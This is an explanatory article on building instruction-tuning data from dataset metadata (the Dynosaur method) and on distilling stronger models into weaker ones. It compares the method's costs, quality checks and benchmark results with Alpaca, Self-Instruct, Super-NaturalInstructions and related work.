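# Making instruction-tuning data from dataset descriptions, and training weaker models on a stronger model's outputs

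## What are instruction tuning, dataset metadata and distillation?

Instruction tuning means further training a language model on examples that each contain an instruction, often some input, and a good response. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two overlap because many instruction-tuning examples come from a stronger model. A cheaper, more limited way to use a teacher is to have it read an existing dataset's metadata, meaning its description and column names, and write an instruction that turns each row into a training example.

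### Base models and instruction tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train a model to do only this, on a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but may not do what the text asks. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping. On 119 test tasks, it scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures how far an answer overlaps with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. After instruction tuning, the same model scored 39.9.

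The training examples have a simple form. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynosaur*, use a collection of Project Gutenberg e-books as their running illustration, and a record built from it could look like this:

- Instruction: Given a Gutenberg passage, generate its title.
- Input: Call me Ishmael. Some years ago, never mind how long precisely...
- Output: Moby-Dick; or, The Whale

The input can be empty when the instruction already contains its subject, as in "Write an essay about school safety". Of the 82,439 examples that Wang and Kordi's method produced, 35,878 had no separate input.

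For training, the developer joins the instruction *I* and the input *x* into a prompt and scores the model on the output, token by token. If the output consists of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_J, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid I, x, y_{<j})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *y*_{<j} for the output tokens before position *j*. Each term is the negative log-probability of the correct token given everything that precedes it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to bring the sum down. The instruction and the input stand only to the right of the bar, so the model reads them but gets no credit for predicting them. That is a choice: Wang and colleagues set the weight of the prompt tokens to zero because it worked better in their runs.

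*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) describes FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter Google model tuned on dozens of datasets rewritten as instructions. Versions trained on bare inputs and outputs, or with only the task and dataset names in front, did substantially worse on kinds of task left out of the training. So the instructions themselves contributed to the gain, beyond practice on many tasks. In the same experiments, tuning helped the two largest models on unseen tasks but hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though later projects got useful results from 7-billion-parameter models.

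### Two forms of distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. A large network, or an average of several, may be accurate but require too much computation to run for many users. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed training a small network to behave like the large one. It argues that the probabilities the large network gives to wrong answers contain information about how that network generalises. For example, an image classifier that correctly identifies a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to "garbage truck" and "carrot", but the first is many times larger than the second. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include that information.

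Such small probabilities hardly affect the loss, however, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. The teacher computes a raw score, or logit, *z*_i for each class *i*, and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

in which *T* is the temperature. Ordinary use has *T* = 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) has a worked case: a teacher that gives three classes 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 gives them 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14 at a temperature of 3. The student trains at the same raised temperature to match these softened targets, by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ *q*_i log *p*_i, where *p*_i is the student's own probability for class *i*. Afterwards it runs at a temperature of 1.

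On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so its information about 3s came from the large network's probabilities on other digits. After they corrected one bias term, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

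Text is a chain of such classifications, one per token. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, working on machine translation, tried two ways of carrying the method over. In the word-level version the student matches the teacher's whole distribution at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k \in V} q(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})\,\log p(t_j = k \mid s, t_{<j})$$

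Here *s* is the source sentence, *t* is the translation, *V* is the vocabulary, *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* is the student's. In the sequence-level version, the teacher translates every source sentence in the training set, and the student trains on those translations as if people had written them. The loss simplifies to −log *p*(*ŷ* | *s*), where *ŷ* is the teacher's translation. This is the ordinary training loss, with the teacher's translations as the targets.

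In principle, the student should learn from every translation the teacher might give, weighted by its probability, but there are too many to add up. Kim and Rush used only the best translation found by beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences at once. They mention random sampling from the teacher as an alternative. Although the chosen translation carried on average only 1.3% to 2.3% of the teacher's probability, this sequence-level training beat word-level training from English to German and roughly equalled it from Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

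An outside customer of a proprietary model can usually take only the second route. Matching probabilities requires a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and the vocabulary in Kim and Rush's English–German experiment had 50,000 entries. Whoever runs the teacher has those numbers. That includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. The customer of a closed model sends a prompt and gets text back. Even an interface that reports probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens leaves out nearly all of the vocabulary. Text is enough for the sequence-level loss, though, and it does not matter whether teacher and student divide words into the same tokens. Distillation from the text of a closed model goes by the name of imitation. (In a further variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores or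 corrects it.)

### What a dataset card holds

Dataset metadata is information about a dataset, including its name, description and data fields (its named columns). Yin and colleagues also count a few sample rows as metadata. Much of this information appears on the dataset card, the page that describes a dataset on a site such as the Hugging Face Hub. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, the card is the README file in the dataset's repository. It begins with a structured block that can state the licence, language, size and task categories, followed by free text.

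The metadata block for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset that Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* uses as an example, lists five fields: id, title, context, question and answers. It also gives the number of rows, 87,599 for training and 10,570 for validation. The field names alone suggest tasks such as answering the question from the context, or writing a question to fit a given context and answer.

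*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) lists the five sections that Hugging Face's community recommends for the free text of a dataset card: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. The structure section is where uploaders can describe the data fields, including their types and whether a task uses them as input or output. The licence goes under additional information. Of the 24,065 datasets on the Hub in March 2023, only 30.9% had a non-empty card, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

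By 1 December 2025, the Hub had grown to 570,802 datasets, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that attributes such as task and language, which uploaders mostly declare themselves, are missing more often than other attributes. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support Croissant, a newer standard for machine-readable metadata. But platforms can fill in only the structural part from the data files, as *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) points out. Information about what the data mean and how they were collected is only in the documentation, if there is any. A model that writes instructions from metadata will therefore probably get column names much more often than a good description.

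### How developers made instruction data up to 2023

At first, people wrote the instructions. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 existing datasets. A template is a sentence with gaps for data fields, such as "If *premise* is true, is it also true that *hypothesis*?" Software fills the gaps from each row of the dataset, so one template can yield as many examples as there are rows. Up to three of the ten templates for each dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of the sentiment of one. Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022) built PromptSource, a tool for writing templates, and gathered over 2,000 of them for roughly 170 datasets.

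The largest effort of this kind was *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). Its 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks with 5 million examples and wrote task definitions averaging 57 words, compared with about eight for a FLAN template. Each submission went through about four to six rounds of review over several days. Writing and reviewing tasks this carefully is slow, and researchers had already built datasets for most of the tasks in these collections.

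Self-Instruct used a model to do most of the writing. Wang, Kordi and their colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks, then showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two it had generated in earlier rounds, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the label before the input, because when it wrote inputs first, they mostly matched one label. A filter dropped any instruction too similar to one already in the pool. The 52,445 instructions and their 82,439 examples cost about $600. When one author checked 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part, yet training on the data raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so no stronger model was involved.

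*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) used just 15 seed examples and a stronger teacher, text-davinci-002, which was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already instruction-tuned. The team showed the model three examples at a time, and it wrote a fourth. This produced 68,478 examples, which automatic rephrasing expanded to 240,670. The team inspected 200 examples and found that 56.5% were correct. They estimated the cost at one or two cents per example, compared with at least 50 cents for human work.

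*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) brought the method wide attention. It simplified the Self-Instruct procedure, reused its 175 seed tasks and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples for under $500. Paying people 50 cents per example would have cost $26,000. Training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89, though the judges were five of the project's own authors. The team allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

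Synthetic data, meaning training data written wholly or partly by a model, is now used far beyond instruction tuning. According to Wilson and colleagues, about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic.

### Which part the teacher writes

A teacher can write only the instruction, the instruction and the input, or the instruction, the input and the answer. In Dynosaur, the teacher writes only the instruction, and the input and answer come from rows of an existing dataset. In Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca, the teacher writes all three.

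The answer is the hardest part of an example to get right. In the check of Self-Instruct's data, 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited it, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Honovich and colleagues tested the parts separately by training a student on 2,000 examples from different combinations of models. The student scored 48.7 on held-out tasks when text-davinci-002 wrote everything, 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, and 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote the answers too. The 4.1 probably exaggerates the difference, since GPT-3's main fault was failing to stop in the right place, and in Self-Instruct the same model gave usable answers when its prompt included worked examples from other tasks.

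The cases also differ in what the student learns to reproduce, because the training loss counts only the answer's tokens. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers when the teacher writes them. If the answers come from an existing dataset, the student learns to reproduce those instead, mistakes included, and the teacher affects the student only through the choice and wording of the tasks.

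## How does a language model turn a dataset's description into training data, and how well does it work?

Dynosaur, which Yin and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, automates the template writing that FLAN's developers did by hand. The language model writes the instructions and identifies which columns hold the input and the answer, so ordinary software can fill in the examples from the dataset's rows. The method is very cheap and most of its examples are sound. The evidence that it trains better models than rival methods is weaker, and the results depend a good deal on the test and the model being trained.

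### From metadata to tasks

Yin and colleagues began with the datasets on the Hugging Face Hub as of 23 February 2023 and kept the English ones whose licences allow adaptation. For each dataset, their scripts collected the name, the summary from the dataset card, the field names and a few sample rows. The name alone can indicate the task. For example, "nli" suggests natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The scripts dropped index columns, which have no content worth predicting, and fields that contain other fields.

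The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The prompt called for up to three tasks and included two of the four worked examples the team wrote, because all four would not fit. For each task, the model returned an instruction, one or more input fields and one output field.

The model goes through this process twice for each dataset, once with the dataset's description in the prompt and once without. The description explains what the dataset's creators intended, but many datasets lack a good one. The team also found that when a description was present, the model stuck closely to it and proposed much the same tasks each time. Without a description, the model works only from the name, the fields and the sample rows. For a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, it might propose writing an article from its title, a title from its article, or a question from its answer.

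Software then deletes any task that names a field the dataset doesn't have, has more than one output field, or uses the same field as both input and output. It also removes duplicates from the two rounds. If a remaining task has fewer than ten distinct outputs, the software treats it as classification and adds a list of the permitted answers to its instruction. It discards classification tasks with extremely lopsided answers, such as those where every row has the same answer. The cut-off at ten is crude, since sorting news into 20 topics is also classification but gets no list.

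Finally, the software pairs each instruction with every row of the dataset. If a dataset has *M* rows and the model wrote *N* usable instructions for it, this produces *N* × *M* training examples. Three instructions for SQuAD's 87,599 training rows could yield 262,797 examples. The team took at most 200 rows per task to save storage.

### One dataset, from prompt to example

The paper prints the prompt for app_reviews, a collection of about 280,000 user reviews of Android apps. Its fields are package_name, review, date and star. One of the prompt's worked examples is SQuAD, with three tasks that the team wrote: answer a question about an article, write a question about an article, and write a title for a passage. The prompt then gives the name app_reviews, two of its rows and its summary. Both rows are four-star reviews of an app with the package name com.mantz_it.rfanalyzer.

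Suppose the model proposes predicting the star rating from the review. (This task is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper.) Both fields exist, there is one output field, and it differs from the input field, so the task passes. If the ratings run from 1 to 5, there are fewer than ten distinct outputs, and the software adds the list of answers. One of the sample rows then becomes this training example:

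- Instruction: Given an app review, predict its star rating. Answers must be one of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
- Input: Great It's not fully optimised and has some issues with crashing...
- Output: 4

With two input fields, the software would write them out as "The package_name is..." followed by "The review is...".

Now suppose the model proposes sorting the reviews by type of app, which is reasonable because the summary mentions 23 categories. The filter deletes the task because no field holds the category. It would also delete a task that asked for both the rating and the date.

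A third task did come from GPT-3.5-turbo. Its instruction is "Please generate a review based on the app name", with package_name as the input and review as the output. In the resulting example, the student is given "com.mantz_it.rfanalyzer" and has to produce one user's remarks about a Bravia television and a rooftop aerial. Yin and colleagues list it among their errors because the input is too unclear for the task. It still passes every filter, because the filters compare field names and nothing in the pipeline checks whether a person could work out the output from the input.

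### What an example costs

GPT-3.5-turbo produced 13,610 tasks from 2,911 datasets, an average of 4.7 per dataset out of a possible six. More than half failed a filter or were duplicates, which left 5,740, about two per dataset. These would have made 1,148,000 examples at 200 rows each. The actual total was 801,900, or about 140 per task, presumably because many datasets had fewer usable rows.

The whole Dynosaur set cost $11.48 in OpenAI fees, which is a fifth of a cent per surviving task and about 0.0014 cents per example. Taori and colleagues paid almost one cent per example for Alpaca, about 670 times as much.

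Most of the 670-fold saving comes from reusing instructions. Alpaca has 52,000 different instructions with one answer each, whereas Dynosaur has 5,740 instructions with 140 rows each. Per instruction, Dynosaur was only about five times cheaper, and part of that difference may come from prices, since Alpaca used a different teacher. The 670-fold saving is therefore real only if the 140th example of a task helps the student about as much as a new task would.

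The $11.48 also excludes the cost of creating the original datasets, such as paying the crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions. Dynosaur is cheap because it reuses work that others have already funded, so it can't help where nobody has done that work.

### How many of the examples are right

To check quality, Yin and colleagues randomly selected 200 instructions with their data and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to mark each as completely reasonable or identify its worst fault. The workers marked 84% as completely reasonable, 7% as having a wrong output, 5% a wrong input and 4% a wrong instruction. The project page gives 79% for the completely reasonable share, probably from an earlier version of the check.

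The paper compares this with 54% for Self-Instruct, though that figure came from a different kind of check. The 30-point gap is still large, and much of it is probably due to Dynosaur's use of existing answers, since answers were the weakest part of Self-Instruct's data.

Most of its remaining errors come from a mismatch between the instruction and the field. One instruction is to write a question and its answers based on a passage, but the output is just "Arthur's Magazine". Since each task has only one output field, an instruction that requires two outputs can't have a correct example. Another instruction is to answer a question about when Beyoncé became popular, but the output field contains a different prompt, which is to write a question. A third is to choose the right answer using input from the COSMOS QA dataset, but it doesn't include that input. Such a mistake can affect every row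 of the task, so one bad instruction may spoil up to 200 examples.

A stricter check would be whether a model that follows the instruction gets the rows right. Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this check in *Prompt-MII* to train a model that writes instructions, though they wanted prompts for a finished model rather than training data. The writer reads labelled rows from a classification dataset and produces an instruction. A second model, which stays fixed, follows the instruction on 20 other rows, and its score is the writer's reward. They trained the writer on 3,430 datasets from Hugging Face and tested it on 90 others, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every label equal weight. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.253 with only a list of the permitted labels, 0.343 with an instruction from the untrained writer, which had read 20 rows, and 0.433 with one from the trained writer. An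 untested instruction therefore probably leaves out a fair amount that would help, even when it reads well.

*Instructify* (Hansen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to images. It uses open-weight models to turn captions, object positions and question-answer pairs from more than 40 datasets into conversations about pictures. A model checks each new question and answer against all the annotations for that picture before accepting it. Students trained on these conversations did 3% better on average, over 12 benchmarks, than students trained on conversations that GPT-4 had written from the same material, so converting annotations doesn't require a proprietary teacher. But the teacher also writes the answers, which risks errors that Dynosaur avoids by copying answers from the datasets.

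### Scores on Super-NaturalInstructions

The main test of Dynosaur as training data uses Super-NaturalInstructions, or Super-NI. Yin and colleagues trained two student models, Google's T5-3B and Meta's LLaMA-7B, on several instruction datasets and measured ROUGE-L on Super-NI's test tasks. The Dynosaur training set had 66,695 examples from 681 tasks, most with 100 examples each, and its instructions cost $1.36 to generate. They had GPT-3.5-turbo sort the tasks into Super-NI's 76 categories and left out every category that appears in the test. The sorting was 96.5% accurate in a check of 200 decisions against human judgements.

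In *MUFFIN* (2023), Lou, Zhang and colleagues later trained models on the same released subset to compare it with their own dataset. Their students were T5-3B, T5-11B and Llama 2 13B, and they averaged results over three runs.

| Training data | T5-3B (original test) | LLaMA-7B (original test) | T5-3B (MUFFIN test) | T5-11B (MUFFIN test) | Llama 2 13B (MUFFIN test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynosaur | 40.4 | 41.2 | 35.65 | 46.42 | 47.08 |
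| Alpaca | 36.6 | 39.0 | 35.25 | 39.62 | 43.65 |
| Self-Instruct | 37.1 | 39.6 | 36.87 | 36.53 | 41.04 |
| Unnatural Instructions | – | – | 41.42 | 45.54 | 46.03 |
| MUFFIN | – | – | 42.63 | 48.32 | 49.71 |
| PromptSource | 38.9 | 38.2 | – | – | – |
| FLAN | 34.6 | 40.4 | – | – | – |
| Super-NI training set | 43.4 | 42.5 | 43.25 | 47.76 | 52.43 |
| Dynosaur and Super-NI together | 44.1 | 43.2 | – | – | – |

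In the original test, student models trained on Dynosaur outscored those trained on Alpaca, by 3.8 points for one model and 2.2 for the other. Dynosaur also beat PromptSource and FLAN, which use templates written by people. T5-3B trained on Dynosaur scored about as well as GPT-3 trained with Self-Instruct (39.9), although GPT-3 has nearly 60 times as many parameters.

Super-NI's own training set did even better, by 3.0 and 1.3 points. That isn't surprising, since its tasks come from the same project as the test and have definitions in the same style. Adding Dynosaur to it raised each student's score by another 0.7 points, according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives a gain of around 1.2. Some of the 0.7 could come from more data, since the combined set was twice as large, at 135,000 examples, and the comparison didn't include an equally large sample of Super-NI alone.

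A bigger problem is how the team chose the 681 tasks. Many of Super-NI's test tasks are classification, but most of Dynosaur's are generation, so the team oversampled classification until it made up 300 of the 681. They also limited the number of tasks from two heavily represented sources, BigScience and Flax Stack Exchange, and dropped programming tasks because these might hurt performance on ordinary language. These choices are sensible for building a training set for this kind of test, but Alpaca and Self-Instruct had no such adjustment, so Dynosaur's gains over them may come from the selection rather than from its method.

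Lou and colleagues got mixed results. With T5-3B, Dynosaur scored only slightly higher than Alpaca, and both Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions did better. Alpaca came close to its original score, but Dynosaur fell almost five points below its own, although Lou and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. However, they placed the input before the instruction, which may have affected the results. With the two larger students, Dynosaur beat Alpaca by 6.8 and 3.4 points and outscored every earlier machine-generated set. It also beat MUFFIN on classification tasks with both of these students, which fits with the oversampling.

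In the same study, Dynosaur's results are weaker outside Super-NI. BBH is a set of 23 tasks chosen for their difficulty, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Llama 2 trained on Dynosaur gave the exact answer on 7.1% of BBH and 17.3% of MMLU, against 21.7% and 36.0% after training on Alpaca. Volunteers who judged answers from all four of the study's benchmarks accepted 30.9% of the Dynosaur model's answers and 32.6% of the Alpaca model's. Lou and colleagues also measured how closely each dataset's instructions resemble those in the tests. The instructions in Dynosaur and Unnatural Instructions are relatively close to Super-NI's, so Super-NI is probably the benchmark of the four on which Dynosaur has the greatest advantage.

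They also trained T5-3B on growing shares of each dataset. For Dynosaur and Self-Instruct, the average score fell at the larger shares, perhaps because of errors in the data. This is evidence against the value of applying each task to many rows to get more examples. If more examples can make the student model worse, the low price per example matters less than the quality and variety of the 5,740 tasks.

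### Which parts of the method matter

Yin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and repeated the Super-NI test:

| Training data | T5-3B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 | 41.2 |
| Only tasks written with the description | 40.0 | 37.6 |
| Only tasks written without the description | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| No list of permitted answers | 37.8 | 37.0 |

Dataset descriptions affect the two student models differently. Compared with training on tasks written both with and without the description, T5-3B loses almost nothing when it trains only on tasks written with it, while LLaMA-7B loses 3.6 points. When the models train only on tasks written without it, T5-3B loses 2.2 points and LLaMA-7B only 0.9. The paper concludes that using both prompts is best, which holds for both models, but it doesn't explain why a different single prompt works better for each. It reports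 one score per setting, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between runs or how much a good description is worth. This uncertainty is a problem for a method built on metadata, but it is also mildly encouraging because many datasets have no description.

The list of permitted answers matters most for both students. Removing it lowers their scores by 2.6 and 4.2 points, leaving LLaMA-7B at 37.0, two points below Alpaca. The list comes from a simple rule that counts distinct values in a column, without using a language model. It probably helps because an instruction such as "classify the sentiment of this review" doesn't specify whether the answer should be "positive", "pos" or "1", and GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't supply that detail from only a few rows.

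### Long answers and human ratings

The second benchmark, LongForm, tests the writing of long texts. It uses METEOR, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference text and gives some credit for synonyms and word stems. When Yin and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Dynosaur, it scored 19.0, compared with 11.5 for FLAN, 8.6 for PromptSource and 6.2 for Super-NI. T5-3B's scores were lower but in the same order: 9.5, 6.7, 4.8 and 3.8.

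The team again fitted the data to the test, drawing a new sample from Dynosaur that included only tasks whose outputs average more than 50 words. The paper describes no such selection for the other three datasets. A model trained on short answers tends to give short answers, which score badly against a long reference. The comparison therefore shows that Dynosaur contains enough long-answer tasks to be useful, but not that its examples are better than FLAN's of the same length. Alpaca offers a somewhat fairer comparison because its answers can run to several sentences. LLaMA-7B trained on Alpaca scored 15.2, a figure the paper takes from LongForm's creators.

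For everyday requests such as writing an email, the team used a set of 252 user instructions and drew another sample. People rarely separate an instruction from its input, so GPT-3.5-turbo merged some of the shorter pairs into single requests. For example, "Please tell me a book written by the given author" and "Victor Hugo" became a request for a book by Victor Hugo. Mechanical Turk workers then compared the answers of two LLaMA-7B models on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, choosing the better answer or a tie on each.

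Ties were the most common verdict in every comparison, at between 43% and 74%. When the team added Dynosaur to Alpaca, the workers preferred the combined model's answer for helpfulness on 18.7% of the instructions (47) and the plain Alpaca model's on 22.2% (56). The combined model was slightly ahead on honesty (17.5% to 17.1%) and harmlessness (15.5% to 13.9%). When the team instead added Dynosaur to GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, the combined model was again slightly behind on helpfulness and slightly ahead on honesty and harmlessness.

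The paper describes this as an improvement "in the majority of aspects", which is correct as a count. But helpfulness matters most in an assistant, and none of the differences is large enough to mean much. The most uneven result was for harmlessness, where Dynosaur with Alpaca beat Super-NI with Alpaca by 39 instructions to 28. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Yin and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that Dynosaur is aimed at solving tasks and has fewer instructions of the kind people give an assistant.

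### Does real data solve the problem with imitation?

Critics of imitation argue that models trained on a proprietary model's outputs mostly pick up its style, without its factual accuracy or problem-solving skill. Yin and colleagues suspect this happens mainly because the instructions are not grounded in actual data. If so, training on real inputs and human answers should avoid the problem.

None of the experiments directly measures factual accuracy or problem solving. ROUGE-L and METEOR measure overlap with a reference answer. The honesty ratings come from workers who were asked to pick the response that "sounds honest", and a false response can sound honest if it is stated confidently.

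Exact-match scores on MMLU partly measure whether a student follows the required format, so Lou and colleagues also scored students by which of the four options each one assigned the highest probability. By that measure, T5-11B scored 27.6% after training on Dynosaur, 30.2% after Alpaca and 54.5% after Super-NI. Random guessing would score 25%. Dynosaur did slightly worse than Alpaca, even though its answers come from real datasets. Super-NI also draws on existing datasets but did far better than both, so grounding alone can't explain its advantage. Its carefully written instructions may have helped, or it may contain more tasks that resemble exam questions.

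### Adding new datasets over time

The "Dyno" in Dynosaur refers to dynamic growth. In 2023, up to 20 May, users added an average of 143.6 datasets a day to Hugging Face. At Dynosaur's average of 0.4 cents per dataset, writing instructions for all of them would cost less than 60 cents a day. Retraining a model from the start each time would cost far more. Training it only on the new tasks instead tends to make it worse at the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier tasks into each new round of training.

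Yin and colleagues asked which earlier tasks to replay. They turned each instruction into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is highest when two of them point the same way. If the current round has *L* tasks with vectors *u*₁ to *u*_L, an earlier task with vector *v*_k gets the score

$$s_k = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos(u_l, v_k)$$

One rule replays the earlier tasks with the lowest scores, whose instructions are least like the new ones, and another replays those with the highest. A third picks the earlier tasks that are most typical of their own round, and a fourth looks for dissimilar tasks by comparing example data and not instructions. The team split Super-NI's training tasks at random into three groups and trained T5-3B on one group after another, each time with 50 replayed tasks from the group before. After the third round,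 the ROUGE-L scores were as follows:

| Tasks replayed | Unseen test tasks | Tasks of the current round | Tasks of the two earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 60.1 | 58.2 and 49.3 |
| Least similar instructions | 44.8 | 63.5 | 59.5 and 53.3 |
| Most similar instructions | 41.0 | 60.0 | 60.9 and 53.0 |
| Most typical instructions | 44.6 | 61.3 | 59.3 and 53.0 |
| Least similar data | 42.8 | 60.3 | 60.7 and 52.7 |

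All four replay rules reduced forgetting by roughly the same amount, but two of them did worse on unseen tasks than no replay. Replaying the least similar instructions gave the best result on those tasks, slightly above the 43.4 from training on all of Super-NI at once. With Dynosaur's own data, the same rule raised the final score from 38.2 to 39.9, slightly below the 40.4 from training on everything together. The team didn't measure forgetting on Dynosaur because 16% of the data is invalid, which would have made the held-out examples unreliable.

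The experiment didn't test a rule that picks old tasks at random, but *InsCL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did. It grouped 765 Super-NI tasks into 16 categories, trained LLaMA-7B on one category after another in three different orders, and replayed 200 examples from each earlier category. The model's score on each earlier category was measured as a percentage of the score of a model trained on that category alone. Averaged over the three orders, the score was 80.8 without replay, 86.2 with the least-similar-instruction rule and 92.0 with random replay. Dynosaur's best rule therefore improved the score by only about half as much as random replay did.

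The InsCL test differs from the original study by Yin and colleagues in two ways. It takes all 200 examples for each earlier category from the single most dissimilar instruction, which covers little of a category that may contain dozens of tasks, while Yin and colleagues spread their replay over 50 tasks. It also measures only forgetting, while the rule's clearest advantage in the original study was on unseen tasks. The method Wang, Liu and colleagues propose keeps part of the idea by replaying more examples from categories whose instructions differ most from the current ones. Within each category, it favours complex and varied instructions. This method scored 93.7, a modest gain over random choice.

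More recently, Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, argue that no fixed proportion of replay can be right throughout training, because the best proportion changes with the new material and with what the model is currently at risk of forgetting. They train a controller on a small model, where experiments take less compute, and then use it to set the mixture for a larger one. On LLaMA-3-8B, over five sequences of new domains, this reduced forgetting by 3.5 points and raised average accuracy by 3.4 points compared with the strongest practical alternative they tried.

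## What can be done when no existing dataset fits the task?

Dynosaur needs a dataset with a column that already contains the right answers, and many tasks have no such dataset. For example, a developer may want a model that explains Python code in plain English when the public datasets contain plenty of code but no explanations. The teacher model then has to write more than the instructions, and how much more depends on the available material. If there is a related dataset, the teacher can rewrite its rows. If there are only plain documents, it has to write questions and answers about them. If there is only a description of the task, it has to write all the inputs and answers from scratch.

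A teacher model that writes many examples from one prompt tends to repeat itself and to produce easy examples. Both problems get worse as the teacher writes a larger share of the data, and much of the research since 2023 has tried to avoid them.

### Borrowing a near match and generating the rest

*Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) combines existing data, used unchanged, with data that the teacher writes in full. The user supplies an ordinary prompt that describes the task, perhaps with a few examples. The system searches the descriptions of datasets on the Hugging Face Hub and shows the user the 25 closest matches. The user picks one, or none, and identifies its input and output columns. The teacher, GPT-3.5-turbo, then writes more examples from the prompt. The system chooses a small pretrained model by its description and trains it on both sets of data.

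The search uses the method from *DataFinder* (Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues, 2023). A neural network turns the request and each dataset's description into vectors, and the system ranks the datasets by the inner product of their vectors with the request's. The team trained the network on 17,495 requests that a language model had drawn from the abstracts of AI papers, each paired with the datasets that the paper used. They tested it on 392 requests written with the help of researchers. On average, the first five results contained 31% of the relevant datasets, compared with 12% for a standard keyword search. Most datasets in the test index had a short description written by a person. Descriptions on the Hub are much patchier, so the search probably misses more there. *FINALLY* (2026) points out that DataFinder ranks datasets one at a time and doesn't look for a set that would work well together.

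For their main cost comparison, the Prompt2Model team pretended that SQuAD didn't exist. They described its task in the prompt and removed it from the search results. The closest remaining dataset was the Children's Book Test, a reading test based on children's stories. They then trained Flan-T5, a model with 250 million parameters, on four sets of data:

| Training data | Examples | Exact answers on SQuAD | Cost of the data |
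|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved dataset | 3,000 | 56.8% | about $0 |
| Generated examples | 3,000 | 44.2% | about $5 |
| Both together | 6,000 | 61.5% | about $5 |
| Hand-annotated SQuAD | 3,000 | 61.6% | about $540 |

The mixture matched hand annotation at less than 1% of the cost, though with twice as many examples. Most of the benefit came from the borrowed dataset, which beat the generated examples by more than 12 points. Using Flan-T5 as the student also helped, because Google had already tuned it on SQuAD as one of the FLAN tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo itself scored only 42.1% with the same prompt, but exact matching counts a correct answer as wrong if it includes extra words, which lowers the score of a chatty model.

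The method failed at writing Python code from requests in Japanese. On ChrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference, the student scored 13.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 37.3. The student scored 16.6 without the retrieved dataset, so using a poorly matched dataset was worse than using none. Viswanathan and colleagues offer two explanations. The generated requests were repetitive, with 45 of the 5,000 being rewordings of a request for the largest number in a list. Also, the available student models had learned either several languages or code, but not both. Those 45 requests are under 1% of the set, so the second explanation seems more important, unless many other requests were also repeated.

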